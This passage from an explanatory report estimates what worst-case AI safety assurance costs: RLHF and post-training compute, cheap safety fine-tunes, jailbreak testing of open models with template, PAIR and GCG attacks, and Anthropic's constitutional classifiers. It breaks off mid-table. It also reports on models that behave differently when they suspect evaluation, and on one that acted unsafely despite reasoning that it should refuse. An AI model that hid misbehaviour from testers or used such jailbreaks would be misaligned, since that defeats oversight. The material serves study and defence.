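# What worst-case AI assurance costs compared with standard safety training and testing

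## What counts as overhead, and what worst-case assurance adds

Developers make large AI models safe mainly by training them to give answers that people rate well and then testing how they behave. Worst-case assurance sets a higher standard by requiring evidence that a system stays safe even when a user, or the model itself, is trying to make it fail. Overhead is the extra computing, delay, lost capability or staff time that comes with methods aimed at this standard. A percentage for overhead means little without its baseline. Anthropic guards some of its Claude models with classifiers, smaller models that screen conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction. Its staff have put the overhead of this safeguard at 23.7%, 3.5% and about 1%, each against a different baseline. The 23.7% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the added cost of running a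 model with the first version of the safeguard instead of unguarded. The 3.5% in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the cost of a successor system as a share of an earlier classifier system's cost. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for the public, gives the successor's cost as roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. The two smaller figures describe the same system and roughly agree, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

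### How developers build and test a model

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the model on an enormous amount of text and other data so that it learns general knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but is hard to steer towards a useful answer.

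Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model responds. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare pairs of answers. Developers train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, and use its scores to train the first model towards higher-scoring answers. Post-training needs much less computation than pretraining but much more human labour.

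Developers run behavioural evaluations between rounds of post-training. These evaluations test a model by its outputs on chosen inputs, without looking inside it. Developers repeat this cycle until the results meet their specification, and then deploy the model. Running the finished model is called inference.

### Typical cases and worst cases

Behavioural evaluation on sampled inputs gives evidence about the typical case. If a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from ordinary traffic and finds no harmful answers, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts produce one (the rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of trials). That is enough assurance for clumsy or mistaken answers, but on a service with 100 million prompts a day it still allows for up to about 30,000 harmful answers a day. The bound also holds only for prompts drawn the same way, whereas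 an attacker searches for a prompt that works and can reuse it once he finds it.

Mainstream evaluations report averages. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts this with the approach of nuclear regulators, who require redundancy and an explicit analysis of uncertainty instead of judging a plant by its expected outcome. The paper also warns that averaging can mislead people who test with attacks, because a mean success rate over a set of attacks can hide one that works every time.

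Worst-case assurance is worthwhile when the stakes are high, but often wasteful when they are low. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) cites a distinction between these settings that the researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2021. In a low-stakes setting, a few bad actions cannot by themselves cause egregious harm, so good average behaviour is enough. In a high-stakes setting, a handful of worst-case actions decides the outcome.

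What worst-case assurance adds also depends on where failures come from. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people conflate two different reasons for pessimism. If failures arise more or less by chance, halving their frequency halves the risk. But if someone is optimising against the defender, closing most of the gaps achieves very little, because the opponent will use one of those that remain. He adds a third reason from cryptography, where designers assume an eavesdropper on every message partly for convenience, since a scheme that survives that assumption also works in easier conditions. A developer who adopts this habit spends resources protecting all traffic, nearly all of which is harmless.

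### Two adversaries

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, sorts risks by who has the bad intent. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who wants help with, say, an attack on infrastructure. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. Mistakes have no adversary, and Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering, including testing, can drastically reduce the risk from them.

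A developer can test its safeguards against hostile users by hiring a red team to play them. Shah and colleagues would give the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers do. The developer can then count the hours of attack, the attempts and the successes.

A model that hides its aims is harder to test because it may recognise the test. Safety benchmarks assume that behaviour under test represents behaviour in use, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines that assumption in 37 open models. The best evidence against the assumption comes from experiments by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, described in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). Suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert misbehaviour, and adding reasoning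 about being evaluated reduced it.

Observational results support the same conclusion, but less firmly. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that runs from chat to the control of simulated robots, reasoning traces suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of those where it acted step by step. One open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion and 39% of the others. That gap may partly reflect which tasks arouse suspicion. Suspicion also did not reliably produce caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that the correct response to a simulated test might be to refuse to pour a liquid, and then poured it. Beam's developer tracks how often the model mentions being tested, but acknowledges in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that a model may know it is being tested without ever mentioning it.

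Most measured costs concern hostile users. Such users exist today, and companies already run defences against them on live traffic and can hire people to attack those defences. The other adversary is a deceptive model, which researchers mostly have to build or play themselves, so the costs they measure are more those of running an experiment than of running a service.

### Leike's three taxes

The alignment tax is the usual name for the total performance, money or time given up to make an AI system safe. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, divided it into three types in his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is capability lost relative to an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, computation and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it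 takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release. By his account, OpenAI's post-training pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three once the team could reuse its code and data.

Researchers commonly measure only the performance tax, as a difference in test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the whole alignment tax as the model's score on a general test suite before safety training minus its score afterwards. The result can be negative, since post-training sometimes improves scores. A two-point drop in a test score has no obvious price, so nobody can add it to a computing bill.

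Leike proposed converting a safer model's drop in score into extra compute. If the model needs T% more inference compute to regain the old score, the tax is T%. One way to spend the extra compute is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and some scoring method keeps the best. Always running best-of-2 doubles the number of answers, so Leike counts it as a 100% tax. He counts running best-of-4 on 10% of tasks as 4 × 10% = 40%.

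Leike's second figure, 40%, does not follow from the same baseline as his first, 100%. If an ordinary task takes one answer, writing four answers on 10% of tasks adds 3 × 10% = 30%. In general, best-of-n on a share f of tasks adds f × (n − 1), which gives Leike's 100% when f = 1 and n = 2. His 40% would be right if the model answered every task once and then, on the hard 10%, threw that answer away and wrote four new ones. Neither count includes scoring the answers.

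The conversion works only for losses that more sampling can repair. If a safeguard blocks a chemistry student's legitimate question, drawing more answers will not unblock it, so wrongful refusals need their own figure, as does delay. The tax a developer can bear also depends on how the model is used. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers. He was far less concerned about AI systems that do alignment research inside a laboratory. If that work would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%.

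### From parameters to computation

Two rules of thumb estimate computation from a model's size. Computation is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOPs per token, and training it takes about 6N. Both rules come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and *CWM* (2025), the technical paper for an open code-writing model, gives a short derivation. When a token passes through the network, called the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOPs. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, because it computes one set of gradients for the parameters and another for the inputs to each layer.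 It therefore adds 4N FLOPs, for a total of 6N. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the factor of 6.

A classifier with 4 billion parameters therefore uses about 8 billion FLOPs per token. If it processes everything that a 40-billion-parameter model reads and writes, the overhead is 10%. With a 400-billion-parameter model, the same computation is a 1% overhead.

In these rules, N should count only the parameters that are active for a given token, because many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, counts them this way. The rules also leave out attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula for a standard design, attention adds a fraction n/(12d) of the 2N, where n is the length of the text in tokens and d is the model's width, the number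 of values it carries per token in each layer. With a width of 8,192, this is about 1% for a text of 1,000 tokens. At roughly 98,000 tokens, attention equals the 2N and doubles the compute per token. The 2N rule therefore understates the compute needed for long agent transcripts, and understates it more for a small, narrow monitor than for the large model it watches.

On real traffic, the 2N rule also gives a much lower overhead for best-of-n than counting answers does. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat service and found averages of about 19,300 input tokens and 607 output tokens. A second answer can reuse the computation from reading the prompt, so it adds 607 tokens to a total of about 19,900, an increase of 3% rather than the 100% given by counting answers. The increase in price is larger because providers charge more for output than for input. If an output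 token costs five times as much as an input token, the second answer adds about 14%.

Training is a fixed cost, incurred once per model, while running is a marginal cost, incurred for every token served. Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter classifier on a billion tokens takes 6N FLOPs per token, as much compute in total as running it on 3 billion tokens. This adds 0.3% to the classifier's running cost if it serves a trillion tokens, but 300% if it serves only a billion. Staff time is also mostly a fixed cost. Leike put the development cost of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, at very roughly 5–20% of GPT-3's, and thought most of it would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. Fixed costs are therefore a much heavier burden for small developers than for large ones, and a published percentage of running cost leaves that burden out.

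### Questions to ask of a published figure

An overhead percentage depends on its baseline, which may be a model without safeguards, an older safeguard, or a larger and more expensive model than the one the reader has in mind. For example, Anthropic ran its new classifiers on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 but stated their 1% overhead relative to Claude Opus 4.0.

The developer of a safeguard is often the only party with access to the bills, and the overhead it reports may be an estimate rather than a measurement. Sharma and colleagues calculated their 23.7% by multiplying average token counts by Anthropic's list prices, without metering any machines. A ratio of prices equals a ratio of computing costs only if the profit margin is the same on both models.

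A classifier's refusal rate depends on the traffic it is measured on. Cunningham and colleagues set one classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Its refusal rate on Anthropic's production traffic was 0.038%. Chemists' questions would presumably raise the rate, as Sharma and colleagues found with their own classifiers.

An overhead figure needs a measure of robustness taken on the same version of the system, because almost any safeguard's overhead can be reduced by letting more attacks through. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues exposed to more than 3,000 hours of paid human attack refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The version with the 23.7% overhead added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals, but it was tested only against automated attacks, so the result of the human trial does not apply to it.

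## The baseline: preference training and behavioural tests

Developers add worst-case methods to models that have already gone through standard post-training and testing, so the cost of those standard steps is the natural baseline. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI made it from GPT-3 and how much computation that took.

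### How RLHF works

OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, whom it hired to write and rank answers. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The dataset had about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors, and the team trained GPT-3 on the full set 16 times.

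The second step produces a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons. The reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). For a pair in which the contractor preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, training reduces the loss

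−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The σ term is the probability that the reward model assigns to the contractor's choice. It is 50% if the two responses score equally and 88% if the chosen one scores 2 points higher. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, partly to save compute and partly because training a larger one could be unstable.

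The third step is reinforcement learning, with an algorithm called PPO. The model answers prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO adjusts the weights to raise the score. No person labels anything at this stage. The quantity that PPO maximises is

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability that the SFT model gives to it. The second term penalises the model for drifting away from the SFT model, because a model that drifts far enough can find answers that score well only through the reward model's errors. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The final version of InstructGPT also kept training on ordinary pretraining text during this step, to limit the loss of other skills.

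### What InstructGPT cost

Ouyang and colleagues report compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, SFT took 4.9, and training the reinforcement learning model took 60. Reinforcement learning therefore used 1.6% as much compute as pretraining, or 1.8% with SFT included. These figures cover only the final runs for the largest model. Ouyang and colleagues write that data collection and all training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they do not give the fraction.

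In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guesses that alignment cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, which is three to twelve times the 1.6% for the final reinforcement learning run. His figure also covers labour and infrastructure, such as writing RLHF code and managing contractors. If the two percentages had the same denominator, the final run would account for between a twelfth and a third of the alignment cost. Its true share is probably smaller, since GPT-3's development cost must also include staff and failed experiments.

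Labour can cost more than compute, as a rough calculation shows. If contractors earning $20 an hour spent ten minutes on each of the 46,000 prompts with human labels, the labour would cost about $150,000. Sixty petaflop/s-days of compute would take 3,600 hours on a modern H100 chip that sustains 400 trillion FLOPs per second, which costs $7,200 at a rental price of $2 an hour. OpenAI paid more for compute on the older chips of the time, and the ten minutes are an assumption, but labour would still be a large expense if either number were off by a factor of several.

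Much of the calendar time also went on people and infrastructure. The nine months that OpenAI needed for GPT-3, and the three it needed later, covered seven sequential steps, from collecting prompts to human evaluation, each of which needed its own debugging. Leike did not expect the time simply to keep falling, because developers will need AI help to evaluate models' work once people struggle to judge it. When he wrote, the infrastructure for doing that well was still being developed.

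### How post-training has grown

Published figures for post-training now range from a fraction of a percent of pretraining to more than 10%. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek put post-training at 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). That is 0.2% of the total, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. This figure probably leaves out some of the real cost, because V3 learned its reasoning skills from DeepSeek-R1, a separate series of models.

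A year later, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its post-training budget exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost, more than fifty times the earlier share. The company trained specialist models in six domains, such as mathematics and agentic coding, and used their answers as training data. It then combined reasoning, agent work and alignment with human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning, partly to stop the model from forgetting one skill while it learned another. DeepSeek gives no separate figure for safety, and the merged stage would make one hard to calculate.

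The most detailed accounts concern Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists the GPU-hours for every stage of training. The two versions of the larger, 32-billion-parameter model are Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly.

| Stage (final runs, 32B model) | Think, GPU-hours | Instruct, GPU-hours |
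|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (shared) | 1,050,287 | 1,050,287 |
| SFT on reasoning examples (shared) | 18,070 | 18,070 |
| SFT on instructions | – | 647 |
| Preference optimisation | 661 | 775 |
| Reinforcement learning | 95,900 | 5,706 |
| Post-training as a share of pretraining | 10.9% | 2.4% |

Preference optimisation here means direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It is Olmo 3's closest equivalent to InstructGPT's preference training, and it took less than 0.1% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. At $2 per GPU-hour, the DPO run for Instruct cost about $1,550.

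Almost all of the growth is in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Think wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average, and generating these attempts used 87% of the energy in Think's own part of post-training. The team used RLVR mainly to improve capability, so it would be a mistake to count it as a safety cost, even though it is part of post-training. Compared with DPO alone, RLVR added 8–13 points on tests of instruction following and 5–6 points on complex reasoning.

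Experiments, failed runs and other development took up 82% of the GPU-hours for the Olmo 3 family. For DPO the share was 97%, so the total was about 35 times the GPU-hours of the final runs. Across both model sizes, post-training used 11% as many GPU-hours as pretraining if only final runs are counted, and 44% if development is included for both stages. Neither figure includes another 4.9 million hours that the team spent generating and filtering training data on a different type of chip.

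Morrison and colleagues measured these hours directly, which makes them more reliable than most figures of this kind. But the hours are a poor guide to FLOPs, because the chips that update the weights during RLVR sat idle about 75% of the time, until the model finished its attempts. Think's own post-training used 14 times as many GPU-hours as Instruct's, but 17 times as much energy.

Outsiders can only estimate the figures for closed models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimated that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1-high used probably less than 10% of the pretraining compute for GPT-4o. It also estimated that such training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the training compute of frontier models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Olmo 3 Think, both from December 2025, were still at roughly a tenth of pretraining compute,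 so either the growth slowed or these two developers were well behind the leading laboratories. The Olmo 3 pattern fits an analysis of financial disclosures that Morrison and colleagues cite, in which Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu estimated that final training runs make up only 10–23% of research and development compute at three major AI companies.

None of these disclosures reports safety training separately. For a model like Olmo 3 Think, standard safety training therefore takes between 0.1% of pretraining compute, counting only preference optimisation, and 11%, counting all post-training. The true figure is probably much closer to 0.1%, since RLVR makes up most of the 11%. Neither figure includes what the developers paid people to write, rank and check examples.

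### What a small safety fine-tune costs

Fine-tuning a model to correct a single fault can cost less than a restaurant meal. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters to avoid three faults: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and leaving out safety warnings.

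Their method uses two copies of the same model. For sycophancy, the frozen copy, called the teacher, sees a multiple-choice question. The other copy, the student, sees the same question with a remark such as "THE ANSWER IS C", where C is wrong. The student writes an answer, and for each token the method computes

log π_student(token | question with remark) − log π_teacher(token | question alone).

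A large positive value means the student assigns the token a much higher probability than the teacher does, presumably because of the remark. Training reduces these differences until the student answers as if the remark were not there. The usual alternative is SFT, which trains the student to imitate answers the teacher generated in advance.

Training three models against sycophancy in this way cost about $50 in total and reduced the average rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%. SFT reduced the rate only to 11.2%, but all six SFT runs cost about $9, including generating the data. For safety warnings, the new method cost between $1.73 and $17.34 per model.

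Han and colleagues calculated these figures by multiplying their logged token counts by the prices of Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The figures cover only the runs that appear in the paper. If the ratio of total to final runs were the same as for DPO in Olmo 3, the sycophancy figure would rise from $50 to about $1,750, still less than a researcher earns in a week or two. The expensive part of such a project is finding out what to train against and building the data.

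### What safety training does to capability

The first version of InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common sense (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation, though OpenAI had not set out to change these abilities. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reduced all of these declines and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on the other three. A stronger penalty for drifting from the supervised fine-tuned model reduced the reward a good deal and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

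Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers did with the model. They used it far more for open-ended writing and brainstorming. On prompts from customers, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. By that measure the alignment tax was strongly negative. But the comparison is little evidence about safety training in particular, because OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and the model would follow a harmful instruction in most cases.

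More recent work has looked at skills that matter more now. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) cites Huang and colleagues (2025) for the finding that reasoning declines more than other capabilities, and Hu and colleagues (2025) for extending the tax to calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Young also reports that Mou and colleagues (2025) found a small but measurable loss in performance from safety training with LoRA.

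Young proposes a geometric theory of why the loss varies. It assumes that safety and a given skill each correspond to a direction in the space of a model's activations (the values it computes as it processes text), with an angle α between them. He defines the tax rate as τ = cos²α. If training can shift the activations by at most a distance B, the largest safety gain that leaves the skill unchanged is B√(1 − τ). At 90 degrees, τ is zero, so a developer can get the maximum safety gain without any loss of skill. At 60 degrees, τ is 0.25, and a developer can still get 87% of the maximum gain without such a loss.

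The theory also predicts that part of the tax shrinks in wider models, because unrelated directions then overlap less by chance. The rest would remain, because it comes from a real overlap between safety and the skill. Young suggests that laboratories could check this by plotting the loss on each task against model size. He does not count the earlier findings as evidence for the theory, since many other theories would fit them equally well.

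Han and colleagues found that the capability a model loses in safety training can depend heavily on the training method. Before and after training, they tested each model on graduate-level science questions, instruction following and mathematics. SFT against sycophancy lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by 15 to 35 percentage points on the three tests, while the on-policy method kept it within about 7 points of its starting scores. SFT against jailbreaks reduced the same model's accuracy to single digits on all three. In other cases, such as training Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to give safety warnings, scores were unchanged within the margin of error under both methods.

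The collapse of gpt-oss-20b probably had more to do with that training recipe than with safety. The jailbreak training used only 100 harmful requests, and SFT made nine passes over them for this model, which may have taught it to refuse nearly everything. The model also has an unusual format for separating its reasoning from its answer. In an earlier attempt at the sycophancy training, faulty examples had taught it to skip the reasoning, and the team had to filter them out. A developer who checked scores after training would notice a drop of 30 points and try something else. The loss remaining in a released model seems to be between zero and a few points on the skills that developers test. The three benchmarks leave much untested, including programming and long documents.

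### What behavioural tests cost

Testing can take more compute than the training it checks. In the jailbreak experiments by Han and colleagues, training took about 16 hours with the new method and 0.3 hours with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Testing took about 72 hours on a single high-end chip. Of those hours, 45 were spent on the attackers, small language models trained with reinforcement learning to jailbreak each target. At $2 an hour, the testing would cost about $145.

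Training and testing take more compute when models reason at length. *Olmo 3* (2025), the family's technical report, gives about nine days for the post-training of the 32-billion-parameter model. Evaluating intermediate versions took a larger share of compute in post-training than in earlier phases, partly because the model wrote long answers to the test questions. The nine days cover much less of the work than Leike's three months, which included collecting the data.

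Olmo 3's training figures also give a rough price for sampling, because the chips that generate attempts during RLVR do the same work as chips that serve users. For Think, those chips ran for 68,500 GPU-hours and training used 18.7 billion tokens, or about 270,000 tokens per GPU-hour. At that rate, a 10,000-token answer costs about 7 cents. The true price may be lower, because the team may have generated some attempts that it didn't use in training.

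Random sampling is a cheap way to find common faults, but it becomes expensive when the goal is to rule out rare ones. At 7 cents an answer, a test with 10,000 random prompts costs about $730, excluding grading. Tightening the earlier bound of 3 in 10,000 to one in a million would require 3 million harmless answers and about 110,000 GPU-hours, or $220,000. That is more compute than Think's post-training took.

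Testers can look for rare faults more efficiently by attacking the model. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran automated attacks on open models with 200 harmful requests and up to ten attempts at each. One pass over one model took 0.5 to 1 GPU-hours with the two attacks that used the least compute and 3 to 10 with the one that used the most. They repeated each test ten times, so each pairing of model and attack took at most 100 GPU-hours, or $200 at the same price of $2 per GPU-hour. The chips they used normally rent for less than $2 an hour.

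People cost far more than automated attacks. Hired attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on Anthropic's prototype classifier, which would have cost about $150,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. That is slightly more than the roughly $135,000 of GPU time for all DPO work on Olmo 3, including experiments. People with expertise in biology or computer security would presumably charge more. Staff must also write the tests, read the transcripts and decide whether the results are good enough.

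Testing also takes calendar time. Epoch AI argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* that developers cannot quickly scale up post-training, because it needs a lot of experimentation and high-quality data, especially for larger and newer models. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors at the time, which Epoch AI thinks helps explain why it did not simply post-train GPT-4.5 further.

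A failed alignment test can also delay a release. If a developer expects a new model to bring in an extra $10 million a month, the revenue lost in a one-month delay would be about 75 times the GPU cost of all DPO work on Olmo 3.

Not all of that loss should be counted as a cost of testing, since the developer would have had to deal with the model's faults eventually. A developer who relies only on standard training and behavioural tests can also face delays, so the estimated cost of worst-case methods should include only the delay they add.

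### What the baseline buys against attackers

Standard post-training makes a model much harder to misuse than a base model, but it does not stop a persistent attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this on Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They used three attacks:

- Templates wrap the harmful request in a ready-made disguise, such as a role-play or an encoded message.
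- PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each refusal.
- GCG uses the target's own weights to search for a string of odd characters that makes it comply, so it works directly only on models whose weights the attacker has.

The table gives the share of the 200 harmful requests for which each attack succeeded within ten attempts.

| Version of Tulu 3 | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
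|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After SFT | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| After DPO | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| After RLVR (final) | 90% | 79% | 54% |

SFT provided all of the protection, and the later stages removed much of it. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO fits too closely to preference data containing few attacks, and that RLVR's simple right-or-wrong rewards may lead the model to refuse less carefully, but they did not test either explanation. The result is awkward for developers because they would normally release the last version. It was the weakest of the three trained versions against every attack except GCG, where it nearly tied with DPO, and the crudest attack worked best against it.

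They also measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of the requests. The final version required 2.8 times as much as the base model for templates, 6.5 times as much for PAIR and 8.5 times as much for GCG. The absolute numbers look too low. The reported figure for templates against the final version is 25.7 trillion FLOPs, including the model that judges whether each answer is harmful. But that judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per answer, so by the 2N rule, judging a single answer takes 32 trillion FLOPs. The success rates in the table do not depend on this accounting. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the computation would take a few seconds on a modern chip.

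Reinforcement learning aimed at safety did not reliably help either. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained this way. The success rate of PAIR attacks fell from 98% to 75%, but the rate for template attacks fell only from 86% to 83%, and the rate for GCG attacks rose from 36% to 67%. They think this is because the safety training used attacks in natural language, which look nothing like the strings that GCG finds.

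These experiments used small open models, an automated judge that makes mistakes, and at most ten attempts per request. Leading commercial models may refuse more reliably, but a real attacker can try more than ten times and adapt to the defence. None of the attacks tested was designed around a particular defence, so the tests probably underestimate what a determined attacker could do to these models.

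The cheap fine-tunes by Han and colleagues did much better on a narrower test. Their trained attackers succeeded on about 97% of held-out harmful requests against the original models and on 0–1% after the on-policy training. The paper reports the on-policy result consistently but gives three different results for SFT: in the abstract, SFT stops 87% of these attacks; in the introduction, the attacker succeeds 87% of the time; and in the results section, the attacker succeeds about 5% of the time. The attacker had only 7 billion parameters, and the training and test requests came from the same benchmark, so a stronger attacker or a different kind of request could still get through.

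## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers

Post-training alone does not stop a persistent attacker, so Anthropic adds weapons classifiers, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers, as a second safeguard. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, single prompting strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues reason that an amateur trying to build such a weapon needs reliable answers at every step, so a safeguard can stop him without blocking everything. If he has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, he gets all ten 0.6% of the time.

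### The first generation

The classifiers take their name from a constitution, a written list of what they should allow and block. For chemistry, the list allows questions about medicines and school experiments, and forbids questions about producing chemical weapons. A language model writes examples of allowed and forbidden prompts and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. When attackers find a gap, the company can amend the list and generate new examples.

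The first generation had an input classifier, which checked the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which checked the model's answer. After each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore still watch answers appear word by word.

Anthropic began with an expensive prototype, the system that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Both of its classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. In a bounty programme, 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and none found a universal jailbreak. The programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour if participants worked 4,720 hours, Sharma and colleagues' central estimate. That is well below the $50 an hour assumed earlier for hired attackers,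 because most bounty hunters are paid only if they succeed.

The next version used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, for both classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's 2025 announcement, 86% of about 10,000 automated jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The 86% is high partly because the researchers kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. They also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many of their own jailbreak prompts as possible within fixed limits on wrongful refusals, so the 4.4% may understate how often jailbreaks would succeed. The 4.4% also depends on the output classifier seeing each complete answer. When Sharma and colleagues simulated cutting answers off midway, harmful information had already reached the user in a further 1.2% of attempts.

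The announcement also reports that the classifiers increased compute by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Anyone can check the compute figure using list prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at the time, so the average exchange of 19,323 input and 607 output tokens cost 6.71 cents. The input classifier processes the 19,323 tokens and generates one token as its verdict. The output classifier processes the 607 tokens and generates none. At Haiku's prices of $0.80 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, the two classifiers together cost 1.59 cents, or 23.8% of the price of the exchange, which nearly matches the published figure.

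About 97% of that cost comes from reading the prompt, so the output classifier is good value. In a sample of attacks from the bounty programme, 14% succeeded against Claude's safety training alone. The prototype's input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

By the same calculation, the prototype's overhead comes to about 89%, because its classifiers cost as much per token as the model they guarded. One of the alternatives that Sharma and colleagues compared, prompting an ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason about each prompt and answer before judging it, comes to about 100%. Fine-tuning a small model for the task therefore removed most of the cost before Anthropic changed the design.

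Anthropic then opened a demonstration of its classifiers, focused on chemical weapons, to the public for a week in February 2025. About 340 people who got past at least one of its eight questions spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight, and Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000. The demonstration was easier to beat than a real service in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. It is still the closest thing to a test of the lower-overhead system by people.

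### Three new designs

The first generation judged prompts and answers separately, and further attacks exploited this. Cunningham and colleagues compared three replacements with their own rebuilt version of the older system, which they call the "last generation". They count a high-risk vulnerability when one attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

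| System | Model guarded | Relative cost | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
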